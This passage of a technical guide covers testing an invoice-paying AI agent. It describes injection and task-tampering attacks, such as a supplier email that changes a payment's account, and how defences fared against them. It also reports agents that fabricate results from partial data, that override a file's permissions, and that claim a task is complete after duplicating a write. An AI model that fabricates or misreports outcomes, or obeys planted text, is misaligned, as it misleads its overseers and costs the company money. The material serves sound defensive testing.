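|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly reduced the standard attack's success, but the adaptive result is weaker evidence. The new text was less forceful than the standard attack, so the agent may simply have been less likely to follow it, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. They did not revise the text after failures or run it against the undefended agent, which would have shown whether it worked at all.

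The averages combine very different results from each environment. In banking, which is closest to the invoice agent's work, the adaptive attack succeeded in 3.7% of runs and the standard one in 1.9%. That is about eight successes against four, in 216 runs each, too few to establish a difference. Progent did not reduce task completion in banking under the standard attack. In the office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a defence, yet Progent cut task completion from 56.3% to 28.5%. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

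### A changed value in a permitted payment

An attacker can exploit the task the agent already has, without giving it a new one. Suppose the employee asks the invoice agent to pay £4,200 to the account in the supplier register. The supplier's email falsely claims that the register is out of date and gives another account number. If the agent acts on that claim, it makes the requested payment to the attacker.

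| | Genuine payment | Altered payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Create payment | Create payment |
| Amount | £4,200 | £4,200 |
| Account | From the register | From the email |
| Rule: this task may use "create payment" | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rule: account must match the register | Allowed | Blocked |

Both payments use the same tool, so a rule based on tool names would either allow both or block both, including the one the employee requested. Distinguishing them requires a rule that checks the account number.

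Even a rule on inputs can fail if its permitted value comes from the wrong source. A Progent policy might at first allow payments to any account because the agent has not yet looked up the supplier. If the rule-writing model then read the email and limited payments to the attacker's account, the change would take effect without approval because it would only remove permissions. The tester should therefore check the source of each value in a rule.

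*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 90 cases for this kind of attack, which it calls task tampering. The cases cover office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes. In one, a buyer's evidence lists a refund of $1,074.99, but the order record authorises $899.99. The user's request always states which record takes precedence, so the agent can resolve the conflict.

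For each case, the researchers wrote several attacks that used different arguments to reach the same harmful result. An objective attack tells the agent what to do, such as issue the larger refund. An observation attack misstates what a figure means, for example by claiming the displayed total leaves out a repair allowance. A state attack misstates a fact, such as the authorised amount. The researchers ran 1,433 attacks on each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, with no defence and again with each of seven defences. The table shows average percentages with no defence and with four of the seven.

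| Defence | All attacks | Objective | Observation | State | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Sandwiching | 10.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 98.5 |
| DRIFT's detector alone | 6.6 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 98.0 |
| Progent | 15.4 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 18.1 | 74.9 |
| CaMeL | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

Progent lowered the attack success rate by only 1.6 percentage points, and it lowered task completion by more than 20 points. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues traced, Progent blocked eight of the 116 harmful calls that two models made. Its rules on inputs blocked all eight, and its rules on tool names blocked none. DRIFT's detector gave the best result among the defences that preserved most of the agent's work, but it was much better at catching instructions than false statements. A company that tested it only with objective attacks would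 have seen the 2.4% figure but not the 12.1%.

CaMeL's 1.3% means little on its own, because the agent completed only 13.3% of its tasks when there was no attack. That is close to the imaginary agent that refuses everything.

The attacks were not revised to get past the defences, so the results for sandwiching and the detector may be too favourable. Progent might have done better with rules written by a person who knew the tasks. Real employees often forget to say which record is authoritative, and that would make these attacks harder to resist.

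### The defenders' case and the cost in lost work

The case for fixed rules is stronger than CaMeL's low completion rate suggests. A detector has to recognise every harmful text an attacker might write, but labelling data as untrusted does not depend on recognising harmful text. If the labels and the rules are correct, untrusted data cannot choose the account for a payment, however the attacker words the email. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded again when its rule checks were switched off, so the protection came from the rules.

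Microsoft researchers also argue that the usual comparison of costs is unfair. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accept that earlier studies found up to 30% lower task completion with such defences on AgentDojo. But those studies counted a task as failed if it needed a call that the rules blocked, while the undefended agent could make the same call without anyone's approval. Few companies would allow that in practice. Many agents already ask a person before every important action, and labels can reduce the number of requests. Kolluri and colleagues therefore propose counting approvals:

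completion rate at k = tasks completed with no more than k human approvals each / tasks run

At k = 0, the agent works alone. With no limit on k, a person can approve any blocked call, so the rate measures only whether the agent can do the task. Earlier studies compared defended agents at k = 0 with undefended agents at unlimited k.

On AgentDojo, basic label checks cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

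Suppose the invoice agent handles 40 payments a week, and 37 go to accounts in the register for amounts that match a purchase order. If every payment needs approval, an employee checks 40 requests and may soon stop reading them. If labels allow the 37 matching payments to go through without approval, the employee checks only three and has time to telephone the supplier. An attack success rate does not measure this security benefit.

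The calculation assumes that people approve the right requests. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs with no attacks, and assumed that a person would agree to every blocked call in a successful run. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole email, after which the agent trusts its contents. For an email that lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals, but it would also cover any instruction the user had overlooked. The tester should plant an attack in an email that a user would plausibly endorse, and let people who do not know about the attack decide whether to endorse it.

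For the invoice agent, a rule that payments may go only to registered accounts is an obvious first choice, because it blocks the most damaging attack and interferes with little genuine work. To decide whether to add a detector or a full system of labels, the company can run the 55 cases and their clean controls under each configuration, with task-tampering cases added. It can then compare which attacks each configuration blocks and how many ordinary tasks it spoils. The log should record whether the detector removed the planted text, the model ignored it or a rule blocked the resulting call. If a single rule stops every attack, one mistake in that rule would expose the company. The company also needs to test separately what happens if a defence is unavailable when the email arrives.

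Progent multiplied the number of model calls by 15 in tests by Narisetty and colleagues. A defence with that overhead could raise the cost of the 1,100 runs from $60 to around $900, and the company would pay a similar multiple to process each invoice after deployment.

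## Tools that fail or return incomplete data

An agent can resist every planted instruction and still pay the wrong amount if the supplier register returns only half its records. The tester uses fault injection, deliberately making a tool fail in a chosen way, to see how the invoice agent responds. Reads are the best place to start because, unlike payments, they are safe to repeat.

### Eight faults and how to respond

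| Fault on a read | What the agent sees | Can a retry help? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error after a long wait | Often | Retry once or twice, then switch tool or report the data unavailable |
| Rate limit | "Too many requests" | Yes, after a pause | Wait and retry, then report |
| Outage | "Service unavailable" | If the outage is short | Retry once or twice, then switch tool or report |
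| Denied permission | "Access forbidden" or a request to log in | No | Use another permitted source or report |
| Changed schema | An error naming an unknown or missing input | Only with a corrected call | Correct the call, otherwise report |
| Malformed output | Damaged data, such as half a record | Sometimes | Retry once, then treat the data as unavailable |
| Truncated data | A valid result that is too short | Sometimes | Request the missing part, otherwise report the gap |
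| Well-formed wrong answer | An ordinary result | Only if the cause is temporary | Compare with a second source and report any conflict |

The retry limits largely follow the rules Kaynar and colleagues gave to a model that supervises agents. The word "permitted" matters in the row on denied permission because the agent at PocketOS responded to a credential problem by finding another token.

The agent can't always tell how long a fault will last. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies "too many requests" as temporary and an exhausted quota as permanent, although both mean the agent has used the service too much. The tester therefore needs one version of each fault that clears on a retry and another that never clears, since an agent that always retries will do well on the first but get stuck on the second.

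The first five faults in the table produce an error message. Truncated data and wrong answers are silent faults, because the response has the expected format and nothing marks it as defective. Malformed output can also be silent. A record that breaks off halfway is visibly damaged, but a date in the wrong field may go unnoticed.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 incidents in an agent system in continuous use. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the model expected data. The model made up a crisis at Hugging Face and wrote a confident industry analysis of it, which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. Every automated test had passed. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, note that people reading the output first caught 70% of that system's silent failures.

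### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared announced and silent faults on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Six models attempted the tasks, with at most one fault per run. The announced faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input. For the silent fault, the tool returned a result of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. A judge model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

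Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with an announced fault and 58.8% of runs with a silent one. Even the lower figure overstates their ability to detect faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked normally. The rates for the three announced faults were within half a percentage point of one another, although each fault calls for a different response. Agents seem to react more to the presence of an error message than to what the tool returned.

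Silent faults had little effect on the final state of the environment. In Kraishan's tests, the final state after a faulted run matched that of an independent fault-free run in 60.4% of cases, while two fault-free runs matched in 63.3%. In these tasks, a wrong value mainly changed what the agent told the user, but the invoice agent copies amounts from what it reads into payments, so the same mistake could lead to a wrong write. Testers who compare faulted runs with a single clean run and expect a perfect match will blame the faults for differences that also occur between clean runs.

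Telling the agent to check every result did not improve detection of silent faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6% in the one pair of models that received this instruction. Reasoning models, which deliberate before answering, changed their next action more often than their ordinary counterparts but noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted an agent as missing a fault if it noticed the fault but wrote nothing about it.

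### What agents do with faulty data

An agent that misses a fault may report a result it never obtained. Kaynar and colleagues measured how often this happens by running four agents through the 30 tasks and nine fault types of RetryRealistic, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. They counted an answer as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or said it could not get the data.

Correct recovery ranged from 18.9% of runs for Llama 3.1 8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. Fabrication ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4, at 62.9%, but fabricated in 19.0% of runs. For an agent with write access, the difference in fabrication matters more than the small gap in recovery, because a fabricated total may go into the ledger without the investigation that a reported failure would prompt.

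The table shows the results for all four agents together, as percentages of runs.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
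| Not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Partial data caused more fabrication than any other fault in every agent. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it added up only the half of the rows it received. The true fabrication rate with partial data is probably higher than 38.3%, since the fault left the data unchanged in over a quarter of the runs where it fired.

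Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. But the type of fault explained only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the model explained 3.8%, so most of the variation must have other sources, such as the task and chance.

A separate experiment gives better support because it kept the task and the faulted call the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they received a notice that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the notice.

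Kaynar and colleagues propose that fabrication comes from silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts degraded data the first time it sees it and builds an answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs where partial or malformed data was due to reach the agent, it repeated the call at most once. This is evidence against the other explanation they considered, that agents retry repeatedly, become confused and then invent something. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs. That does not prove that retrying prevents fabrication, because a call that keeps failing gives the agent no data to misuse.

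Written reasoning offers some protection against fabrication. When the agents had to act without it, they recovered just as often, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding about reasoning models, but that study compared different versions of a model, while this one removed a step from the same agents. An instruction never to invent data lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall. It didn't help when the data was partial, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, because such an instruction can't help an agent that treats its data as complete.

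The recovery rate for denied permission is low partly because the test stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's recovery rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing permissions counts as a clever repair in a sandbox, but in a company's accounts system it could override a deliberate access control, so a tester should decide in advance whether to count it as a success or a violation.

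### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a second agent, the Monitor, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents used. Once an error has appeared, the Monitor reviews each step and can advise the agent, for instance to stop retrying a call that will never work. It also checks the final answer:

1. For a sum, average or count, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved.
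2. For other figures, code checks whether any of the main ones appears in a tool result.
3. If the answer contains no figure to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate it.
4. In the remaining cases, the language model checks whether the answer addresses the question asked.

If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once. An earlier version simply asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the model's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones.

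The Monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Fabrication fell for every agent, but Claude Haiku 4.5's correct recovery fell by 5.7 percentage points. Without the language model's check in step 4, fabrication fell only to 13.4%. The Monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, which is considerable for agents that took about 11 steps.

The Monitor was least useful on partial data, where agents fabricated most. It reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never acted, because it acts only after an error and truncated data does not produce one. Recalculating the total doesn't help either, because the $32,000 was the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

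### Three benchmarks and their different questions

Other fault tests measure different things, so their success rates are not comparable. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests whether agents succeed repeatedly when users reword requests and tools fail at random. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) limits the number of steps, calls and retries. ToolMaze, by Zhu and colleagues, measures whether agents can find another way to complete the task after a failure.

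| Benchmark | What it varies | What it measures | What was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench | Wording, share of calls that fail, repeated runs | Correct final state | Two language models, 1,280 runs |
| ToolMisuseBench | Type of fault, within fixed limits on calls and retries | Success within a number of calls | Three rule-based programs, 1,000 test tasks |
| ToolMaze | Announced or silent, temporary or permanent, number of alternative routes | Task success, recovery and wasted calls | Nine language models, 2,000 cases |

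ReliabilityBench tested agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old models. When one type of fault was injected at a time, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits. The paper concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but each fault type had only 80 runs, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits is just four runs (79 successes against 75). Rewording the requests reduced Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, so fault tests should use more than one wording.

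Partial data looks almost harmless here, unlike in RetryRealistic. One likely reason is that faults affected only 15% to 20% of calls, so many runs may have contained none. Another is that the grader checked the final state, for example whether a meeting was in the calendar, and an agent can often book a meeting with incomplete data.

ToolMisuseBench says little about language-model agents because Sigdel and Baral tested only simple programs, all of which completed 25% of the tasks. A program that repaired faulty calls recovered from half of the timeouts, while one without repairs recovered from none. Yet both completed about half of the tasks with timeouts, so recovering from an error is not the same as finishing the job. The benchmark's main measure is still worth copying:

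success at k = tasks completed with at most k tool calls / tasks run

With this measure, an agent can't improve its score by retrying indefinitely.

ToolMaze gives the clearest comparison of silent and announced faults. It counts an agent as having recovered from a fault if the agent retried successfully, took another route, or stopped when no route remained. With a prompt that warned of possible failures, the nine models recovered from 81.4% of the temporary announced faults they encountered but only about 28% of the temporary silent ones. They recovered from 38.1% of permanent announced faults and about 18% of permanent silent ones. Among the six open models, each tenfold increase in size raised ordinary task success by 17.9 percentage points but recovery by only 4.9.

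The warning helped some models substantially. With temporary silent faults, it raised task success from 6.75% to 43.25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5.75% to 27.75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kraishan's instruction to check results had no such effect. ToolMaze's prompt also told the agent what to look for and when to stop, and the silent faults in ToolMaze included physically impossible values and responses unrelated to the request. A plausible but wrong invoice amount is more like Kraishan's altered numbers, so a warning in the invoice agent's prompt may do little to help the agent catch it.

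### How the error reaches the model

An agent can respond differently to the same error depending on where the harness places it in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026). They left some errors in the tool result, as most harnesses do. For others, they wrote a note describing the failed call, with one sentence of guidance, such as that a retry should succeed or that the agent should tell the user what happened. They either added the note to the user's earlier message and deleted the failed call from the conversation, or put it in a new user message after the failed call.

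When a temporary error stayed in the tool result without guidance, five of six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. A note with guidance made most models choose the right action far more often, but deleting the failed call could make a model do worse. After a permanent error, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when the error stayed in the tool result and in 100% when the note followed the failed call in a new message, but in only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. Two Llama models had this problem. For the other models, keeping or deleting the failed call made almost no difference on average. A company that changes how its harness formats errors should therefore repeat the fault tests on its own model.

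Woo and colleagues then built the new-message form into the harness, the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze's announced faults, it raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for larger ones. The harness had to infer the type of each error from its wording, and it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of the errors. A harness given the type of each fault in advance did 17 to 19 points better still. On Kraishan's tasks, the guidance had no measurable effect.

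In a small test, a data service refused to give a coding agent the data it needed. Without the notes, the agent still wrote a result file in 5 of 12 runs, and it must have fabricated the contents. With the notes, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

The simplest improvement for the invoice agent is to have each tool label its errors as temporary, correctable or permanent. When a payment call fails, the harness should not add a message saying that a retry will succeed, because Woo and colleagues tested such messages only where repeating a call was harmless. They also warn that copying error text into a user message gives the text more authority, which an attacker could exploit by planting instructions in it.

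### A truncated supplier list

Suppose an employee asks the invoice agent to record the total needed for this month's supplier payments in the ledger and email the figure to the finance director. The agent calls "look up supplier" without a name, which returns every supplier and the amount owed to each. The company owes its six suppliers £4,200, £1,850, £960, £3,100, £2,400 and £5,290. The tester cuts the response off after the fourth supplier.

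| | Full list | List received |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 | 4 |
| Total owed | £17,800 | £10,110 |

The agent correctly adds the four amounts it received, writes £10,110 in the ledger and emails the same figure to the director. Every call has succeeded, but the company will be £7,690 short.

An assertion, a condition that software checks before it lets the agent continue, can catch this. The harness would run it before "update ledger" or "send mail" uses the total:

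allow the write only if suppliers received = suppliers in the register, and total received = total of open invoices in the ledger

The harness blocks the write because the truncated response contains four rows instead of the expected six. The expected count has to come from a separate query, because counting the rows in the response would give four for both numbers. The comparison with the ledger covers a different fault, in which the list is complete but one amount is wrong.

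After blocking the write, the harness should notify the agent that two suppliers are missing and that it can look them up by name. If those lookups also fail, the agent should report that the list is incomplete and give no total.

Software can also derive such conditions from recorded runs. Panthi and Abdelfattah recorded clean runs and extracted rules that had always held, such as that a price is positive or that one field is a fixed multiple of another. When a later result broke a rule, their system added a warning and a list of other tools the agent could use. Across four models on 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, this raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. The improvement came from the list of tools, since a warning alone had no measurable benefit.

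Detection fell to 46% when the faults broke rules of a kind the system had not learned. In a retail test, warnings about totals that did not add up had no measurable effect on task completion. The system only gives advice, which an agent may ignore. That may be acceptable for a read, but the harness should enforce the condition before a payment or a ledger entry.

The tester should run the case with both the cut list and the full list. With the cut list, the agent passes if it finds the two missing suppliers and records £17,800, or if it reports the gap and the effect ledger shows no entry or email with a total. The runs with the full list show how often the assertion blocks correct work, which could happen if a colleague adds a supplier between the two queries.

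## Retrying a write whose outcome is unknown

The invoice agent can retry a failed read with only a few seconds' delay, but repeating a failed payment can cost the company £4,200. When the payment tool times out, the request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have paid the supplier and the reply got lost. The bank may also still be processing the request and pay after the agent has stopped waiting. Engineers call this last case a late commit.

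The table shows how many payments the supplier receives in each case, depending on what the agent does next. A blind retry sends the request again without checking whether the first one worked. A read-back checks whether a write took effect, for example by querying the bank's list of recent payments. The invoice agent would need a sixth tool for that. An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a write so that the service executes the request only once, even if it is sent again.

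| Agent's response | Bank never received the request | Bank paid, reply lost | Payment still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Read-back, then retry if no payment appears | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Referral to a person | 1, after a delay | 1 | 1, if the person waits or can see pending payments |

The read-back row assumes that the bank's list is up to date. If new payments take two minutes to appear, an immediate read-back can lead to a duplicate in the middle column too. The same-key row assumes that the first request carried the key and that the bank still has the key on record. Doing nothing more would avoid every duplicate but leave the supplier unpaid in the first column.

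### Test pairs with a hidden difference

When a tester injects timeouts into payment requests, an agent that never retries gets a perfect score if every payment went through, and so does an agent that always retries if none did. The tester therefore needs pairs of runs in which the agent sees the same timeout and the only difference, hidden from the agent, is whether the payment went through.

Li credits this design to Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), which used 81 templates for software-engineering tasks. Li reports that the five models in that study retried blindly about half the time unless they could query the operation's status or had a stable key. Sun left out delayed visibility and partly completed writes.

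LIMBO, Li's set of six simulated services, uses such pairs for timeouts and for HTTP 500, a general server error. The simulated clock moves forward by the same amount in both runs. If the agent's first request is invalid, the service returns its real error and LIMBO saves the fault for the next matching call, so the mistake doesn't spoil the pair.

Li also checked whether anything revealed the hidden outcome to the agents. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of matched pairs, compared with 82% of pairs with the same hidden outcome, so the agents evidently could not tell the outcomes apart.

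### What nine models did in LIMBO

Li's September 2026 preprint covers 25,930 episodes, each a single run of one task. Nine models worked through 12 task templates, such as billing several customers or announcing a software release. The 12 types of fault included timeouts, server errors and redelivery, in which the network delivers one request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success message. The agents could wait, refer a problem to a simulated operator who knew what had actually happened, and list uncertain operations in their final report. Every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once.

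The table gives the percentage of episodes with a duplicate for each of three groups of faults, and the exactly-once success rate over all faults. The first group covers lost replies, misleading server errors and half-finished batches, where an immediate read-back can show what happened.

| Model | Duplicates, read-back can help | Duplicates, late commit | Duplicates, redelivery | Exactly-once success |
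|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 | 79 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 | 69 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 | 71 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 | 71 | 75 | 71 |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its episodes, and Li left it out of the combined figures. When only the reply was lost, the first six models, which Li classes as frontier models, duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before retrying. After a misleading server error, the rate was 8%. The two weaker models had rates of 18% and 47%. When the write had never happened, the agents completed the task in 99% of episodes, so they were not avoiding duplicates by refusing to retry.

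The same frontier models duplicated 56% of late commits and 74% of redelivered requests. In one of Li's examples, Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish an announcement on LinkedIn, and the request timed out. It checked the list of recent posts, didn't find the announcement, and published it again. It then finished the other steps and reported the task complete. The original post also appeared, ninety seconds after the first request.

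Waiting as these agents did was no help either. All 123 agents that waited a minute or more before repeating the write duplicated it. Nearly all of them had waited as long as the documentation said a finished write takes to appear, but the original write had not finished yet. Of the 84 episodes in which the agent never repeated the write, 99% ended with exactly one effect, but only because the original write was still going to finish. If it had been lost, the task would not have been completed.

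GPT-6 Astra did best on late commits. Its 95% interval (13% to 42%) does not overlap with Claude Opus 5.5's (51% to 82%). In Li's example, Astra faced the same LinkedIn timeout and asked the operator instead of posting again. The models hardly differed on redelivery, because the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. The quarter of cases without a duplicate presumably involved writes that accept a key or are harmless to repeat.

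Unexpectedly, agents duplicated writes less often when they had no way to check them (13% of episodes) than when they had an up-to-date read-back (28%) or a delayed one (31%). Frontier agents asked the operator 87% of the time when they had no read-back, but when they had one, they trusted it even if it could not show a write still in progress. Giving the invoice agent a payment list could therefore make late commits more dangerous unless the agent also has instructions on when an empty list does not rule out a payment.

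When Li removed the instruction to act exactly once and repeated the same episodes with six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults where a read-back could help, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. The rate for redelivery hardly changed. Most of the increase in the read-back group came from the weaker models, which went from 29% to 51%. An employee who asks the invoice agent to pay what is due won't usually add that each payment should happen once, so the test request shouldn't say so either.

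All six services are simulated, and the margins of error are wide because the tasks were built from only 12 templates. Li also ran several of the analyses, including the one without the instruction, after seeing earlier results. The exact percentages may not carry over to another company's tools. The distinction between faults that a read-back can resolve and those it can't is much more reliable, because it also follows from a proof.

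### Why checking cannot be enough

Suppose the bank's payment tool accepts no key. Li compares two cases that begin with the same timeout. In one, the request is lost, and in the other, the bank makes the payment after a delay of δ. Let λ be the time a completed payment takes to appear in the bank's list. Suppose also that when the request is lost, the agent always pays the supplier within a time T by checking and retrying.

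1. If the request is lost, the supplier can get the money only through a second request. The agent must therefore send one within T of the timeout.
2. If the bank is merely slow, the payment appears in the list only after δ + λ. Until then, every check returns the same result as if the request had been lost.
3. So if δ is greater than T + λ, the agent sees the same evidence in both cases up to the moment when it retries. It therefore retries in the second case too.
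4. The original payment then goes through, and the supplier has been paid twice.

For example, if the agent always retries within ten minutes and payments take two minutes to appear, any payment that goes through more than 12 minutes after the timeout becomes a duplicate. Checking more often doesn't help, because every check returns the same empty list. An agent that waits longer before retrying has a larger T, but a longer delay in the payment will still produce a duplicate.

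The argument leaves two options. The agent can refer the case to a person instead of guaranteeing payment. Alternatively, the bank can promise that no request takes longer than some limit Δ, so the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. None of LIMBO's tools has such a limit in its documentation.

To measure the effects of waiting, Li had software delay every repeated write and check again before sending it. When late writes always took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave exactly-once success in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied at random from 40 seconds to two hours, a five-minute wait gave 67% and a one-hour wait 84%, with episodes lasting 50 simulated minutes on average. Li chose that range of delays, and the success rates depend on it. A company would need its own bank's delay figures to know how long to wait.

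With a key, the agent doesn't need to know the delay. If the original request and the retry carry the same key, the bank executes whichever arrives first and ignores the other. The agent can keep sending the request until it gets a reply, which ensures at least one payment, and the key ensures at most one. The key also prevents a second payment if a request is redelivered, since both copies carry it.

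### How an idempotency key works

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how version 1 of the payments company's API handles keys. The client creates a unique key and sends it with the first request. Once execution begins, Stripe saves its response under that key. If the client sends the same key again, Stripe returns the saved response instead of charging the customer twice. If the client reuses the key with different details, such as another amount, Stripe returns an error.

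Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. Lead Bank, which has a similar interface, keeps keys for 48 hours. If the invoice agent's payment times out on Friday afternoon and the agent retries on Monday morning, the old key won't prevent a duplicate payment at either company. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells clients not to retry after 24 hours with either the old key or a new one. They should look up the payment and, if they still can't establish what happened, contact support.

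The key also doesn't always reveal the outcome. Stripe warns that a request that returned a 500 error may have taken effect. Every retry with the same key returns the saved error, so the agent can't find out by retrying whether the money moved. Li's proof assumes that repeating the request eventually produces a confirmation, which doesn't happen here. The key prevents a second payment, but someone still has to look up the first. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a fault-injection study from November 2026, reports no repeated effects in its main comparisons when actions had stable identities and the receiving service checked them. But uncertain outcomes stayed uncertain when the experiment removed the step that queries the service after a failure.

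The client can also get the keys wrong, and *Stop Means Stop* (2026) distinguishes two such mistakes. If every attempt gets a fresh key, the service can't detect a repeat. If two different payments share a key, the service refuses the second one. The second mistake is less harmful, because the refusal is visible and nobody pays twice.

One way to avoid both is to derive the key from the thing the payment is for. Stripe suggests the number of a shopping cart, and the invoice agent could use the invoice number. An invoice payable in two instalments would then need two keys. Another method is a formula. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key as follows:

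key = hash(agent, type of action, details of the request, time period)

A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same inputs. The time period is the weak point because, if periods are an hour long, an attempt at 10:59 and a retry at 11:01 get different keys, while two genuine payments of the same amount to the same supplier within one hour get the same key. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends saving the intended action and its key before sending the request. If the program crashes before recording the result, its replacement can find and reuse the key.

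### Whether agents use the keys they have

In LIMBO's original version, only the billing service and one of the social platforms accept keys. Li added support for keys to every write that is unsafe to repeat and reran four of the models. The agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In a third version, the software around the model, which Li calls the guard, added the keys automatically. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a duplicate.

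| Fault | Few writes accept keys | Every write accepts keys | Every write accepts keys, guard adds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Misleading server error | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Late commit | 61 | 9 | 7 |
| Batch half finished | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Redelivery | 74 | 7 | 0 |

Exactly-once success reached 99% with the guard and keys on every write, far above what any choice of model achieved. The tool contract is what a tool guarantees about repeats, visibility, errors and undoing. For late commits and redelivery, it accounted for 81% of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis could explain, while the model accounted for 8%. The model's share was 53% for faults that a read-back can resolve.

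The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. In 432 late-commit episodes, the agent retried the write with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate. Li suggests that the harness should assign one key to each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies.

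Changed keys seem to be far more common after a crash. Rubicon found that the key had been regenerated in 29 of 66 crash recoveries (44%), according to a summary by Trofimov and Novikov. In LIMBO, the agent still has the conversation containing the original key, but after a crash it may not, which could explain much of the difference. Rubicon also proposes that the harness, the software running the agent, should own the key. A test of the invoice agent would miss this problem unless it restarted the harness between the first and second payment attempts.

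### Retries and checks in the harness

Many programs that connect to online services retry failed requests by default. When Li had software retry calls up to three times after timeouts, server errors or rate limiting, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. A frontier model would have checked after a lost reply, but the harness had already resent the write. Turning off automatic retries for writes without an idempotency key is probably the easiest fix in this area.

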